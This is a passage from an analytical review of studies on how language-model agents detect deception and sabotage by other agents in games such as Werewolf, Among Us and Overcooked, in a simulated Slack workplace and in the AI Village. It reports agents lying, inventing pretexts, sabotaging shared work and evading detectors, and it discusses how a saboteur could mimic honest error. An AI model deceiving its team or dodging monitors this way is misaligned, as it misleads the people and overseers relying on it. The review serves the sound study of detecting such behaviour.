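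A fixed threshold becomes less reliable in longer games. If three flags trigger an accusation and errors are independent, an honest assistant has a 26% chance of being accused within 10 rounds and an 85% chance within 25. A detector for longer games would need to use the share of suspicious rounds or raise the threshold as the game goes on.

There are several reasons to treat the accuracy figures with caution:

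- Musaffar and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the observer knew the correct answers. They write that they withheld them, but their prompt lists the correct option for each round. With that information, the observer could simply count the assistant's mistakes.
- The observer could read the people's chat, so it may have relied on their complaints about the assistant as well as on its actions.
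- All the helpful samples came from the first 10 rounds and all the malicious ones from later rounds. The observer may have learned something from how people behave late in a game. Teams whose assistant stayed helpful throughout would have been a good control.
- The 10-round test had only 50 samples, so an accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Still, actions could expose a silent saboteur. Suppose an honest assistant is wrong in 20% of rounds, whether or not the team is split. A saboteur is also wrong in 20% of rounds, but only when the team is split. If the team is split in 40% of rounds, the saboteur is wrong in half of those. Now suppose an assistant makes two mistakes in four split rounds and none in six others. A saboteur is about nine times as likely as an honest assistant to produce this record, so it would raise a 5% prior probability of sabotage to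 about 33%. Real evidence would be weaker, because hard questions both divide teams and cause honest mistakes.

A saboteur could avoid detection by making the same mistakes in the same situations as an honest assistant, but then it would do no more harm than the honest one. The perfect mimic in the guessing game does not face this trade-off because the listener has to judge it before the object is revealed, whereas the trivia observer eventually learns which answers were right.

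### What each check requires

| Check | What it requires | When it can give a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a proposal | A model of the game that can estimate each side's payoff | Before the listener acts |
| Broken promises | A specific promise and the speaker's later moves | After the speaker acts |
| Planned deception | The same, plus the speaker's private plan | After the speaker announces a move, if the plan is available by then |
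| Belief misalignment | The true facts and an estimate of the listener's beliefs | After the conversation, as a rule |
| Pattern of actions | Several rounds of moves, and preferably the correct answers | After several rounds |

These requirements limit where a listener can use each check. Few tasks outside games have a value function as good as Cicero's. Belief misalignment is mainly useful to developers who set up test dialogues, because a listener who already knew the facts would seldom need to ask about them. Observed moves are easier to obtain, and the exposure formula from the earlier section gives the chance that random checks will catch a lie. But in Diplomacy, all orders take effect at once, so France would already have left Burgundy undefended by the time it learned that Italy had broken its promise.

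## How well listeners inside the conversation spot the deceiver

In a study by Cui and colleagues, language models judged statements from Werewolf games one at a time, with labelled examples from the same speaker for comparison, and were right 61% to 70% of the time. A villager in the game has no such examples and has to debate and vote while making up its mind, but it can question the other players and watch them over several days.

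### Werewolf players who rate each other

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, collected judgements from players during the game. They ran 100 games between language-model agents, each with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who inspects one player each night and a doctor who protects one. Whenever a player speaks in the debate or explains a vote, it privately records whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, a distortion, a misdirection or a fabrication. The other players privately give their own verdicts on the statement and a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The program then updates each listener's running suspicion of the speaker:

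new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × previous suspicion

The last two statements make up 91% of the result, so older impressions fade quickly.

The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often players deceived. Its abstract says werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but the results by role show a much higher rate for every role.

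| Speaker | Statements | Share the speaker called deceptive | Average suspicion from listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 47.9% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53.3% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55.1% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 60.8% |

Villagers labeled their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did, probably because the label also covers cautious omissions. The label is therefore a weak sign of which side a speaker is on. The researchers also scored listeners against these labels, so a listener who correctly trusted a guarded villager could be marked as having missed a deception.

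By this standard, the listeners flagged 57% of deceptive cases (702 of 1,228) and 44% of truthful ones (213 of 483), where each case is one listener's verdict on one statement, so a flag multiplies the odds of deception by only 1.3. Agarwal and colleagues report a precision of 72%, a recall of 48% and an accuracy of 52%, but calculating from their counts gives 77%, 57% and 57%. Even a precision of 77% is modest, because 72% of the cases were deceptive. Flagging every case would therefore have given an accuracy of 72%, compared with the listeners' 57%.

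Players suspected the werewolves barely more than everyone else, with average suspicion of 53.3% for werewolves and 51.7% for all other speakers combined. The seer and doctor attracted more suspicion than the werewolves did. Suspicion of the seer averaged 57% before it revealed its inspections and 48.5% afterwards. Players with a good reason to withhold information seem to have looked as guilty as the werewolves.

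Agarwal and colleagues conclude that listeners improve with time. They report that suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed at 44% to 46%. This would be good evidence that staying in a conversation helps, but it conflicts with their other results. In their table of suspicion at the end of the game, villagers rate werewolves at 46%, below the seer at 54% and the doctor at 52%. Also, at the reported rate of 1.6 percentage points per round, a 10-point rise would take about six rounds. The average game had only 2.6 rounds of voting, so the final values must come from the few games that lasted much longer.

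The amount of data is unclear too. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 100 games would produce 3,240 statements. The abstract reports 7,320, while the table by role covers 324, the number expected from ten games. Another table, sorted by type of deception, shows that on average 51% of listeners flagged statements that the speaker called truthful, but only 40% flagged fabrications. At best, *WOLF* is weak evidence that listeners in the game did slightly better than chance.

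### Do language models lie better than they detect lies?

Agarwal and colleagues began with a hypothesis from earlier games, that models' ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. *WOLF* can't test this because it doesn't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), one of the first such studies, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play characters locked in a house with a killer among them. After each murder, the survivors talked and voted to banish someone. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 pairwise comparisons, apparently because it was more persuasive in the discussions.

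In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) tested three models in ten games each, with three traitors and seven faithful players per game. When GPT-4o played, only 10% of the faithful players' votes were for traitors, and 93% of the traitors survived. The figures were 56% and 33% for DeepSeek-V3, and 55% and 33% for GPT-4o-mini. A faithful player voting at random on the first day would choose a traitor 37.5% of the time, so GPT-4o did much worse than guessing. Curvo suggests that deception skills may scale faster than detection skills.

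Every player in a game was a copy of the same model, so the traitors' success can't show whether GPT-4o was good at lying, bad at detecting lies, or some of both. To measure the two skills separately, researchers need to mix models in games, so that each model plays both roles against many others.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 seven-player games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They gave each model one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Elo ratings rise after a win and fall after a loss, by more when the result is unexpected. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through tasks were much better impostors than the others, but about equally good crewmates.

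This is the best evidence for a gap between lying and detecting, and it concerns relative progress. Both ratings start at 1,500 and depend only on results against the other side, so they can't show that a model lies better than it detects in absolute terms. The design may also exaggerate the difference, because a strong player has less influence on the result as one of five crewmates than as one of two impostors. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, without identifying an impostor.

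Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, used a smaller game that avoids both problems. After the first night, only three players remain. The mafioso is guilty, the detective knows it, and the villager has to decide which of them to believe. The other two normally vote against each other, so the villager's vote settles the game. Ten models played 14,000 games in various combinations, and a simple formula predicted the results well:

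log-odds of a mafia win = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. Raising v from 1 to 2 lowers the mafia's chance of winning from 27% to 12% if the detective is better by one unit, but raises it from 73% to 88% if the mafioso is. So v, which the researchers call detection, is closer to a measure of how strongly the villager responds to the more convincing speaker, and this helps only when that speaker is honest.

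Larger models did not score consistently higher across the three roles. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, voted correctly as the villager 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected from chance. Detection also depended on honest players speaking up, since a villager can hardly use evidence that nobody has mentioned. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew as the detective in the first round of nearly every game, but Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role at all in 70% of its games.

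By 2025, some models had improved more as liars than as listeners, but the pattern was not general. For 2026 models, there appears to be no published test that rates the same models in both roles against mixed opponents. *Four Bridges* (2026) reports that recent models deceived in 73% of cases on average in a game designed to tempt them, with rates from 6% to 100%. Within the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families, the more capable versions were no more honest than the others. These figures measure how often models deceive, not how well. The listeners in the game were so sceptical that honest advice also had less effect, and this general distrust doesn't show that they could tell who was lying.

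### The accuser or the accusation

Recent models seem to be better listeners in at least one respect. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how an accusation changes a listener's beliefs. They took 200 seven-player Werewolf games between language models, marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, and then tested other models.

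1. The model receives everything that one surviving player on the village side has seen up to the accusation.
2. It rates the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf).
3. It reads the accusation, together with its own earlier ratings.
4. It reports how far its belief about each of the two has moved, again from −3 to +3.

The researchers tested 40 configurations of open-weight models ranging in size from 1 to 120 billion parameters. In a smaller, preliminary test they added six closed models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before the accusation, the smallest models rated true wolves an average of 0.80 points higher than true villagers. The gap was 1.31 for the largest open models and 2.01 for the closed ones.

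The next table shows how far an accusation moved the listener's belief about the accused. A positive number means more suspicion.

| Listener's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser's real side | Open models up to 4 billion parameters | Open models from 30 billion | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Village | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Trusted | Wolf | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Distrusted | Village | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.46 |
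| Distrusted | Wolf | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

Listeners responded mostly to who they thought the speaker was. Once a wolf had earned their trust, its accusations worked at least about as well as a villager's, even on the closed models. Yang and colleagues also found that true and false accusations had similarly large effects when the listener trusted the accuser. The content of an accusation apparently did little to help listeners judge whether it was true.

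Judging an accusation by its source can be reasonable, because the listener's trust is based on earlier play and many accusations contain no new evidence. If a villager is sure that the accuser is a wolf, only one of the other five players can be the second wolf, so each has a 20% chance of being it. If wolves avoid accusing their teammates, the target's chance is even lower. The closed models became less suspicious of the target when they distrusted the accuser, whereas the smallest open models became more suspicious.

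Open models also trusted a player more simply for accusing someone. After a direct accusation, their suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.51 points if it was a villager and by 0.34 if it was a wolf. This habit is harder to defend because wolves have every reason to accuse people and so benefit from it. The closed models became 0.50 points more suspicious of wolves who made direct accusations and 0.26 points less suspicious of villagers who did.

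Costa and Vicente found that listeners also respond to things unrelated to the evidence or the speaker's record. Detectives won about 7 percentage points more often when they spoke last, and players called Bob did about 2 points better than players called Diana.

The belief-shift results come from models that read a game played by others. The models had no vote and no role of their own to protect, so they were only partly inside the conversation. Showing them their earlier ratings may also have made them less likely to change those ratings.

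### Private doubts in a simulated workplace

Players of Werewolf know that somebody is lying and have to say who, whereas colleagues at work usually have no warning and no reason to accuse anyone. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates such a workplace on Slack. Four employees have their personal AI agents divide up the team's next tasks. Alice and Carol have each said in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob because of harassment, but one of them has to. Dan's agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for reasons.

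An agent that won't accept the task with Bob can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, or refuse to explain and leave the task unstaffed. In the main experiment, 107 of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid Bob gave a false or misleading reason. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

To find out whether the other agents noticed, Taraz and colleagues used 82 runs with a stricter instruction to keep secrets. A language model read each agent's reasoning, notes to its employee and public messages, and listed every point at which the agent came to believe another agent wasn't being truthful. It found 187 such doubts in 60 runs, not counting 26 that the agents raised and then dismissed. The agents were firmly convinced in 93 cases and suspicious in 94. Dan's agent had the most doubts, with 62, and most doubts were about Alice's and Carol's agents.

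About half of the doubts (95) concerned misrepresentations of what someone had said or agreed to earlier, such as calling a division of tasks settled when it wasn't. Another 46 concerned false claims about the speaker's own situation, 27 concerned pretexts, 14 other false claims of fact, and 5 selective accounts. Listeners often had doubts when a speaker cited an obstacle that could easily have been worked around, such as a clash that affected only one proposed meeting time.

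The doubts didn't match the kinds of deceit agents used. Under the same strict instruction, 41% of Alice's and Carol's agents misled others with true statements that weren't their real reason, and 28% made false claims. Yet pretexts and selective accounts together made up only 17% of the doubts. Agents may mainly doubt what they can check, such as what people agreed, which any agent can see by scrolling back through the channel.

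The agents made 62% of their doubts public on Slack. They told only their own employee about another 18%, and the remaining 20% never showed in anything they wrote to others. Open confrontations varied in tone. One of Carol's agents told Alice's that a new reason given after a ruling was a rewrite. Another privately concluded that Alice's was exaggerating a scheduling problem, so it listed the hours when Alice was free and asked her to switch tasks. In other cases an agent avoided confrontation, as when one of Bob's thought that Carol's was refusing a task in protest but only asked Dan's for a decision.

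Some agents also guessed the secret. In 62 of the 82 runs, Alice's or Carol's agent considered that the other woman might be avoiding Bob too, which was true. Dan's agent had a similar thought in 19 runs, and in at least one it decided not to ask because Bob could read the channel.

Bob's own agent did worse. In the main experiment, there were 38 runs in which nobody directly revealed the secret. The agent explicitly considered that someone might be avoiding Bob in only eight of them, and eventually dismissed the idea in six of those eight. Taraz and colleagues didn't check whether the 187 doubts were correct, so neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate can be calculated from their count.

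### Why counting accusations is not enough

A researcher who had read only the Slack messages would have missed more than a third of these doubts and recorded the agents as trusting. The same error would distort a detection score. Suppose a listener privately identifies 60% of deceivers and wrongly doubts 20% of honest partners, but voices only 62% of its doubts of both kinds. Counting only accusations would give a catch rate of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. The listener would seem to miss 63% of deceivers when it misses 40%. A model with the same judgement that voiced more of its doubts would look like a better detector.

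Accusations can also overstate suspicion, because a werewolf accuses players it knows to be innocent. Statements of trust can be unreliable too. In one of Costa and Vicente's games, Claude Sonnet 4 told the others it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted against her.

Listeners who keep their doubts to themselves mislead the other listeners as well as the researcher. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) describes a test in which agents decide privately, see ambiguous public signals from their peers, then state a public decision and what they think the others privately believe. Agents can misread their peers and publicly agree on an outcome that the group didn't privately support. In a group with a deceiver, several agents could each take the others' silence as trust in the deceiver and drop a suspicion they all share.

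Researchers can measure agents' private beliefs by questioning them outside the conversation. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), agents discuss a claim in a chatroom where an attacker is trying to mislead them. Before the discussion and after every round, each honest agent answers a question about the claim in a separate call that the others never see. A language model then classifies the private answer and the agent's public statements independently. An agent that speaks in the middle of a round has heard some of the others since its last private answer, so the cleanest comparisons match what the first speaker said with its private answer before the round, and what the last speaker said with its private answer after it.

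Asking listeners whether a statement is honest may itself make them doubt it. The players in *WOLF* had to judge the honesty of every statement they heard, which may be one reason for their many false alarms. Taraz and colleagues instead read the reasoning an agent had already produced. This avoids prompting doubt, but it works only for models whose reasoning is open to inspection, and it detects only doubts that appear in that reasoning.

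## What suspicion costs the shared task

Looking for deceit takes time and attention away from the task. In the guessing game, a questioner rewarded only for identifying its partner's type became worse at finding the object. A redundant question that tests the partner replaces one that could have narrowed the choice. In a team, a listener who voices a suspicion may also interrupt honest teammates or get one of them excluded.

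### Three bad teammates in a kitchen

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measured some of these losses in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve soup. In the paper's version, the language model GPT-5.4 mini runs all four players. Players 1 and 2 bring onions and tomatoes to the cutting boards, Player 3 slices them and takes the slices to the pots, and Player 4 cooks and serves. A game lasts 180 seconds, and the score is the number of soups served. The agents chat while they play, so the team can't stop to discuss a doubtful message before acting on it.

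In three quarters of the games, Player 2 has hidden instructions to behave in one of these ways:

- The Reneger agrees to a job in chat and then does a different one.
- The Misallocator does its own job but keeps taking over other players' jobs as well.
- The Disruptor keeps to its role and its word, but leaves ingredients on random tables instead of where the next player needs them.

Each bad teammate misbehaves in about 30% of the relevant steps. Its teammates can't talk it out of this because the chat doesn't affect its moves. The experiment used three kitchen layouts, four types of team (one for each of the three bad teammates, plus a healthy team), and two instructions on how closely to monitor teammates. Each combination ran for 30 games, for a total of 720.

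The next table shows the results with the milder monitoring instruction, pooled across the three kitchens. A game lasts at most 250 action steps.

| Player 2 | Soups served | Step at which a teammate first noticed a problem | Games in which a teammate named Player 2 | Games in which one message named Player 2 and described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 7.4 | – | Not reported | Not reported |
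| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor did the most damage and went unnoticed the longest. The same was true with Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3.5-35B in place of GPT-5.4 mini. But any message that reports a fault in production or proposes a new division of labour counts as noticing, even if the speaker has no idea who is responsible.

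### Why naming the culprit was not enough

Heo and colleagues measured recovery by comparing how fast teams served soup before and after they noticed a problem. Teams with the Reneger clearly improved, and teams with the Misallocator showed a smaller, less stable improvement. Teams with the Disruptor did not reliably improve, even though they named Player 2 most often. Recovery instead followed how often a team joined the name to a diagnosis.

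The likely reason is that Player 2 never changes its behaviour, so the team can recover only if the others rearrange their own work. A description of the problem often tells them how to do that, while naming Player 2 doesn't. In one game, a player told the Reneger that the tomatoes were already in the pot, then said it would serve. This corrected what the Reneger had led the team to believe about the kitchen and reassigned a job. In 48.3% of the messages correcting the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plan instead of telling Player 2 what to do.

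The Reneger is easy to diagnose because anyone can compare its promise with its next move. The Disruptor's teammates could see that a tomato slice was missing, but the cause was an item that had ended up on the wrong table several steps earlier. In 64 of 90 games, the teammates repeated a request without adding new information about the kitchen.

The three bad teammates differ in other ways too, and the Disruptor's damage may simply be harder to repair, however well the team understands it. A fairer comparison looks at teams with the same kind of teammate. The paper doesn't report this comparison directly, but its averages imply approximately these figures:

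| Bad teammate | Soups when the team named Player 2 but never added a diagnosis in the same message | Soups when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Misallocator | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Disruptor | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The difference for the Reneger is probably too large to be chance, but the other two differences could easily be chance. The Reneger difference could also have another cause, because agents may find a kitchen easier to describe when it is running well. The evidence for diagnosis is therefore suggestive for the Reneger and weak for the other two kinds of bad teammate.

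### How often would the team blame an innocent Player 2?

Naming rates of 88% to 97% mean little unless we know how often healthy teams named the same player. The paper doesn't report this, because Heo and colleagues coded the chat only for games with a bad teammate.

There are two reasons to expect it to be high. The first is that whenever the software detects a possible hold-up, it prompts an agent and requires it to speak and to address one player by name. If the speaker picked one of its three teammates at random each time, six messages would name Player 2 at least once in 91% of games.

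The other reason is Player 2's position at the start of the production line. In a small pilot, the researchers gave the Disruptor's instructions to other players. Teams took until step 77 to name the Disruptor when it was Player 2, step 138 when it was Player 3, and step 118 when it was Player 4. Heo and colleagues think the slower teams first blamed the players who supply the ingredients. If so, an innocent Player 2 gets blamed for faults further down the line, and some of the 97% would have occurred with anyone in that role.

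If healthy teams also named Player 2 in nine games out of ten, being named would not be evidence of sabotage. The figures for naming with a diagnosis also lack a control, though a team addressing players at random is less likely to produce such figures.

### What closer monitoring gained and lost

With the milder instruction, agents point out a bottleneck and ask the player responsible for that job to deal with it. With the stronger one, they must name the responsible player, state what they have observed and give a corrective order in one message. The researchers expected this to help most with the Disruptor, where teams had the most trouble combining a name with a diagnosis.

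| Player 2 | Soups with milder monitoring | Soups with stronger monitoring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 | −0.2 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 | +2.1 |

Stronger monitoring helped with the Disruptor, but it reduced healthy teams' output by 37.5%. Judging from the chat logs, agents seem to have mistaken ordinary delays for a teammate's failure and issued unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupts two players, because one has to stop to write it and the other to answer. Most of these delays would have resolved without a correction. This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no count of the interruptions.

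The gains may be larger than a real team could expect. The stronger instruction tells agents to look for role takeovers, mismatches between words and actions, and badly placed items, which are exactly the habits of the three bad teammates. A team that didn't know what trouble to expect wouldn't have that list.

### The break-even point

A team that doesn't know whether it contains a Disruptor can use these figures to decide how closely to monitor. If p is the share of teams that contain one and the rest are healthy, stronger monitoring raises average output when:

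2.1 × p > 3.0 × (1 − p)

The stronger instruction would raise average output only if more than about 59% of teams (3.0 / 5.1) had a Disruptor. If only 5% did, it would reduce average output from 7.7 soups to 5.0.

The break-even is higher for the Misallocator, at about 67%. The stronger instruction is never worth using against the Reneger, because it doesn't help even when the Reneger is present. If all three kinds of bad teammate were equally common, at least 73% of teams would have to contain one for the instruction to break even.

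A team could also start with milder monitoring and switch to the stronger instruction after a warning. Switching would be worthwhile only if the probability of a Disruptor, given the warning, exceeded 59%. With the first section's example detector and a 5% base rate, one flag raises the probability to only 30%, while two independent flags raise it to 77%. The team should therefore wait for the second flag, assuming the stronger instruction works as well mid-game as from the start.

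All these figures depend on averages whose origin is unclear. In the paper's appendix, healthy teams average 7.4 soups and teams with the Disruptor average 4.7, pooled across all three kitchens under the milder instruction. In the monitoring comparison, the averages are 8.0 and 2.7 for what should be the same conditions. That comparison also pools the kitchens, according to the appendix, but the reported count is 30 pairs of games, which is the number for a single kitchen.

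The averages don't match the results in any single kitchen either. On average, healthy teams finished three soups ahead of teams with the Misallocator, and 30 pairs of games would almost certainly have been enough to detect a gap that large. But when Heo and colleagues tested each kitchen separately and corrected for the number of tests, they found no significant gap in any of them.

The break-even is very sensitive to this. If the pooled figures of 7.4 and 4.7 are right for milder monitoring, and stronger monitoring still gives 5.0 and 4.8, then the stronger instruction gains only 0.1 soups with a Disruptor and loses 2.4 without one, which would put the break-even at 96%. The finding that close monitoring can slow a team without a Disruptor is better supported than the 59% figure.

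### Unreliable colleagues who mean no harm

Many teammates who give bad information are careless or distracted, and a team may be able to repair the damage without deciding whether it was deliberate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Perfect Teammates* with UnCoBench, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks. In each task, a coordinating agent has to collect facts from several other language-model agents that hold separate records.

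In the paper's example, the coordinator must check whether any of three candidates qualifies to run a mine and, if so, calculate that person's relocation package. One candidate, Marcus Vance, meets all the conditions and should receive 60,000 Australian dollars. The researchers ran every task with reliable colleagues and again with each of three faults.

| Fault | Example | What the coordinator has to do |
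|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | A colleague reports that Vance failed his April background check, but the job requires the March check, which he passed | Notice the month and ask for the March result |
| Incomplete | A colleague says that Vance has between 5 and 30 years' experience, when the minimum is 12 | Ask for the exact number |
| Missed | A colleague doesn't answer | Ask again |

The researchers tested 13 models as coordinators. The results for five of them show how much performance varied. An answer counts as correct only if both the decision and the number are right.

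| Coordinator | Reliable colleagues | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 7.7% | 47.5% | 76.1% |

Most coordinators recovered from silence by asking again, although this could be slow. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.97 rounds instead of 2.18 and spent about half the extra rounds waiting. Plausible information about the wrong month or place was much more damaging, because many coordinators never questioned it. Opus 5 followed up in 90.8% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%.

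To find out which step was going wrong, Huang and colleagues gave six models increasingly specific help after the faulty reply. They told the coordinator that one exchange needed attention, then which one, then what was wrong with it, and finally what to ask for.

Once they knew what to request, all six models came close to their accuracy with reliable colleagues when replies were incomplete, and four did when replies were misaligned. The other two, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B, still did badly, so noticing the fault was not their only difficulty. When the colleague had missed the request, five of the six models hardly needed help.

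Adding a general warning to four models' instructions that some colleagues might be unreliable helped very little. Accuracy with misaligned replies rose by 2.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and fell slightly for the other three. The largest change was in tasks that combined all three faults, where Qwen3.8-27B improved from 13.5% to 18.9%.

The warning also did little harm, reducing accuracy with reliable colleagues by at most 1.6 points. The stronger instruction in the kitchen did far more harm, but that instruction was for agents to confront each other while they worked, whereas a warned coordinator can check a reply without interrupting anyone.

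None of the successful recovery steps required the coordinator to judge intent. A coordinator that asks for the March result doesn't need to know whether its colleague was careless or lying. But Huang et al. designed the colleagues to give the right information when asked the right question. A saboteur could answer the follow-up with a false March result, and the coordinator would then need other evidence, such as a second colleague's records.

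### A wrongful exclusion in the AI Village

The agents in the kitchen could blame a teammate but couldn't remove it. Agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents work together on their own computers, could remove teammates during a game in March 2026. Their task was to build a role-playing game for web browsers. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and those who rolled a 1 spent the day as saboteurs, trying to slip references to eggs into the role-playing game. With 12 agents, there would be an average of two saboteurs a day.

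The agents could hold up to four meetings a day to discuss who was a saboteur and vote. An agent who lost the vote had to stop working on the project until the next morning.

GPT-5 was the victim of the clearest wrongful accusation. Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, reports that technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the others wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur. The evidence was weak, because someone who searches a long enough file for a short pattern will probably find it.

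More capable agents also mistook weaker agents' errors for sabotage. In these errors, DeepSeek-V3.2 made up a die roll and Gemini 2.5 reviewed code poorly. Human judges similarly mistake apparent incompetence for lying.

The agents correctly identified Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as saboteurs, though Haiku had announced its plan in the group chat. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got one reference past the others on their second attempt. Tekofsky doesn't give a full count of the votes, so we can't calculate what share of accusations were false.

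The project still produced a working game. According to AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), the agents wrote about 120,000 lines of code and tests in nine days, including two egg references. This account comes from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

There was no comparison week without saboteurs, so nobody knows how much more the agents would have built if they had trusted each other. They spent some effort writing and updating scanners for suspicious words, and required two reviewers for every change. These reviews may also have caught ordinary bugs, so some of that effort may have been useful even without saboteurs.

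Removing an agent meant losing its useful work, even when the accusation was right. On one of its days as a saboteur, Opus 4.6 contributed 13 legitimate changes to the game. An egg reference does almost no harm, so a team that cared only about the quality of the game might have done better to keep its saboteurs. That policy would be bad in a project where one hidden change could do serious damage.

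### Lie-detection tools and accusations among people

People are usually slower to accuse than the agents in the AI Village, partly because a false accusation can hurt the accuser as well as the accused. A tool that flags lies could weaken this restraint by letting accusers blame the tool if they are wrong. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues tested this with 2,040 judges in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024).

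Each judge read one statement about a stranger's weekend plans and decided whether it was true, knowing that half the statements were lies. Judges earned £0.50 for a correct answer, but knew that an accusation could cost the statement's author a bonus. Some judges had no tool, some automatically saw the verdict of a program that was right 66.9% of the time, and others could buy that verdict for £0.05.

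The paper reports how often judges accused the author and how often those accusations were right. The last two columns follow from these rates and the even split between lies and truths.

| Condition | Judges who accused the author | Lies they caught | Honest authors they accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.2% | 16% | 23% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30.4% | 37% | 24% |
| Verdict available for £0.05 | 31.8% | 33% | 31% |
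| Program on its own | 63.9% | 81% | 47% |

Both ways of offering the tool raised accusations by more than half. Showing the verdict to everyone more than doubled the share of lies caught and hardly increased false accusations. People who could choose whether to see it also caught more lies, but they falsely accused many more honest authors.

The difference comes from how people used the verdict. Only 31% of those who had the choice bought it, but when the verdict was "lie", 85% of these buyers made the accusation. Among judges who were shown a "lie" verdict without asking for it, only 40% did. Buyers therefore turned most of the program's false alarms into accusations, while the other judges disregarded many of them.

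Buyers don't seem to have been much more accusatory to begin with. In another condition, people who tried to buy a verdict but didn't receive one accused the author 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who hadn't asked, a difference that could be chance. An earlier version of the study also found a trade-off. Among people who chose the tool, false accusations rose by 18 percentage points and undetected lies fell by 36, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

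The trade-off would be much worse if lies were rarer. If only 5% of statements were lies, someone who acted on every flag would accuse about 11 honest people for each liar.

People also follow bad tools when they don't know how bad the tools are. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts from an old American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one tells the truth. Participants guessed which contestant was honest, then saw an AI adviser's choice and could change their answer. The adviser was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and some participants knew the rate.

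The worst adviser lowered participants' accuracy below what they had achieved alone, but only when they didn't know its record. The best adviser helped whether or not they knew its record. Participants who didn't know the adviser's quality relied on it too much because they expected AI to be better at the task than it was. Each participant saw only five transcripts, and the worst adviser's set consisted mainly of ones that GPT-4 had got wrong, so the size of the effect might differ with other material.

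Knowing that a tool is accurate doesn't remove the reluctance to accuse. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people verdicts from a fictitious classifier that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the classifier more closely when it was more accurate. But they deviated more from its confident verdicts, especially when those were accusations. Their input either made the classifier's judgements worse or had no effect.

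Part of the effect of confidence may come from the scale, which ran from −50 for a certain lie to 50 for a certain truth. Someone who ignored the classifier and always answered 0 would be 5 points away from an unsure verdict of −5 but 45 away from a confident one of −45. The scale can't explain why people resisted accusations more than confident verdicts of honesty. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people did so because they overrate their own ability to spot lies, assume honesty by default and worry about the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

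In the experiment, this reluctance was a mistake, because half the statements they drew on were lies. It might be sensible where lies are rare, because even an accurate tool could then produce mostly false accusations.
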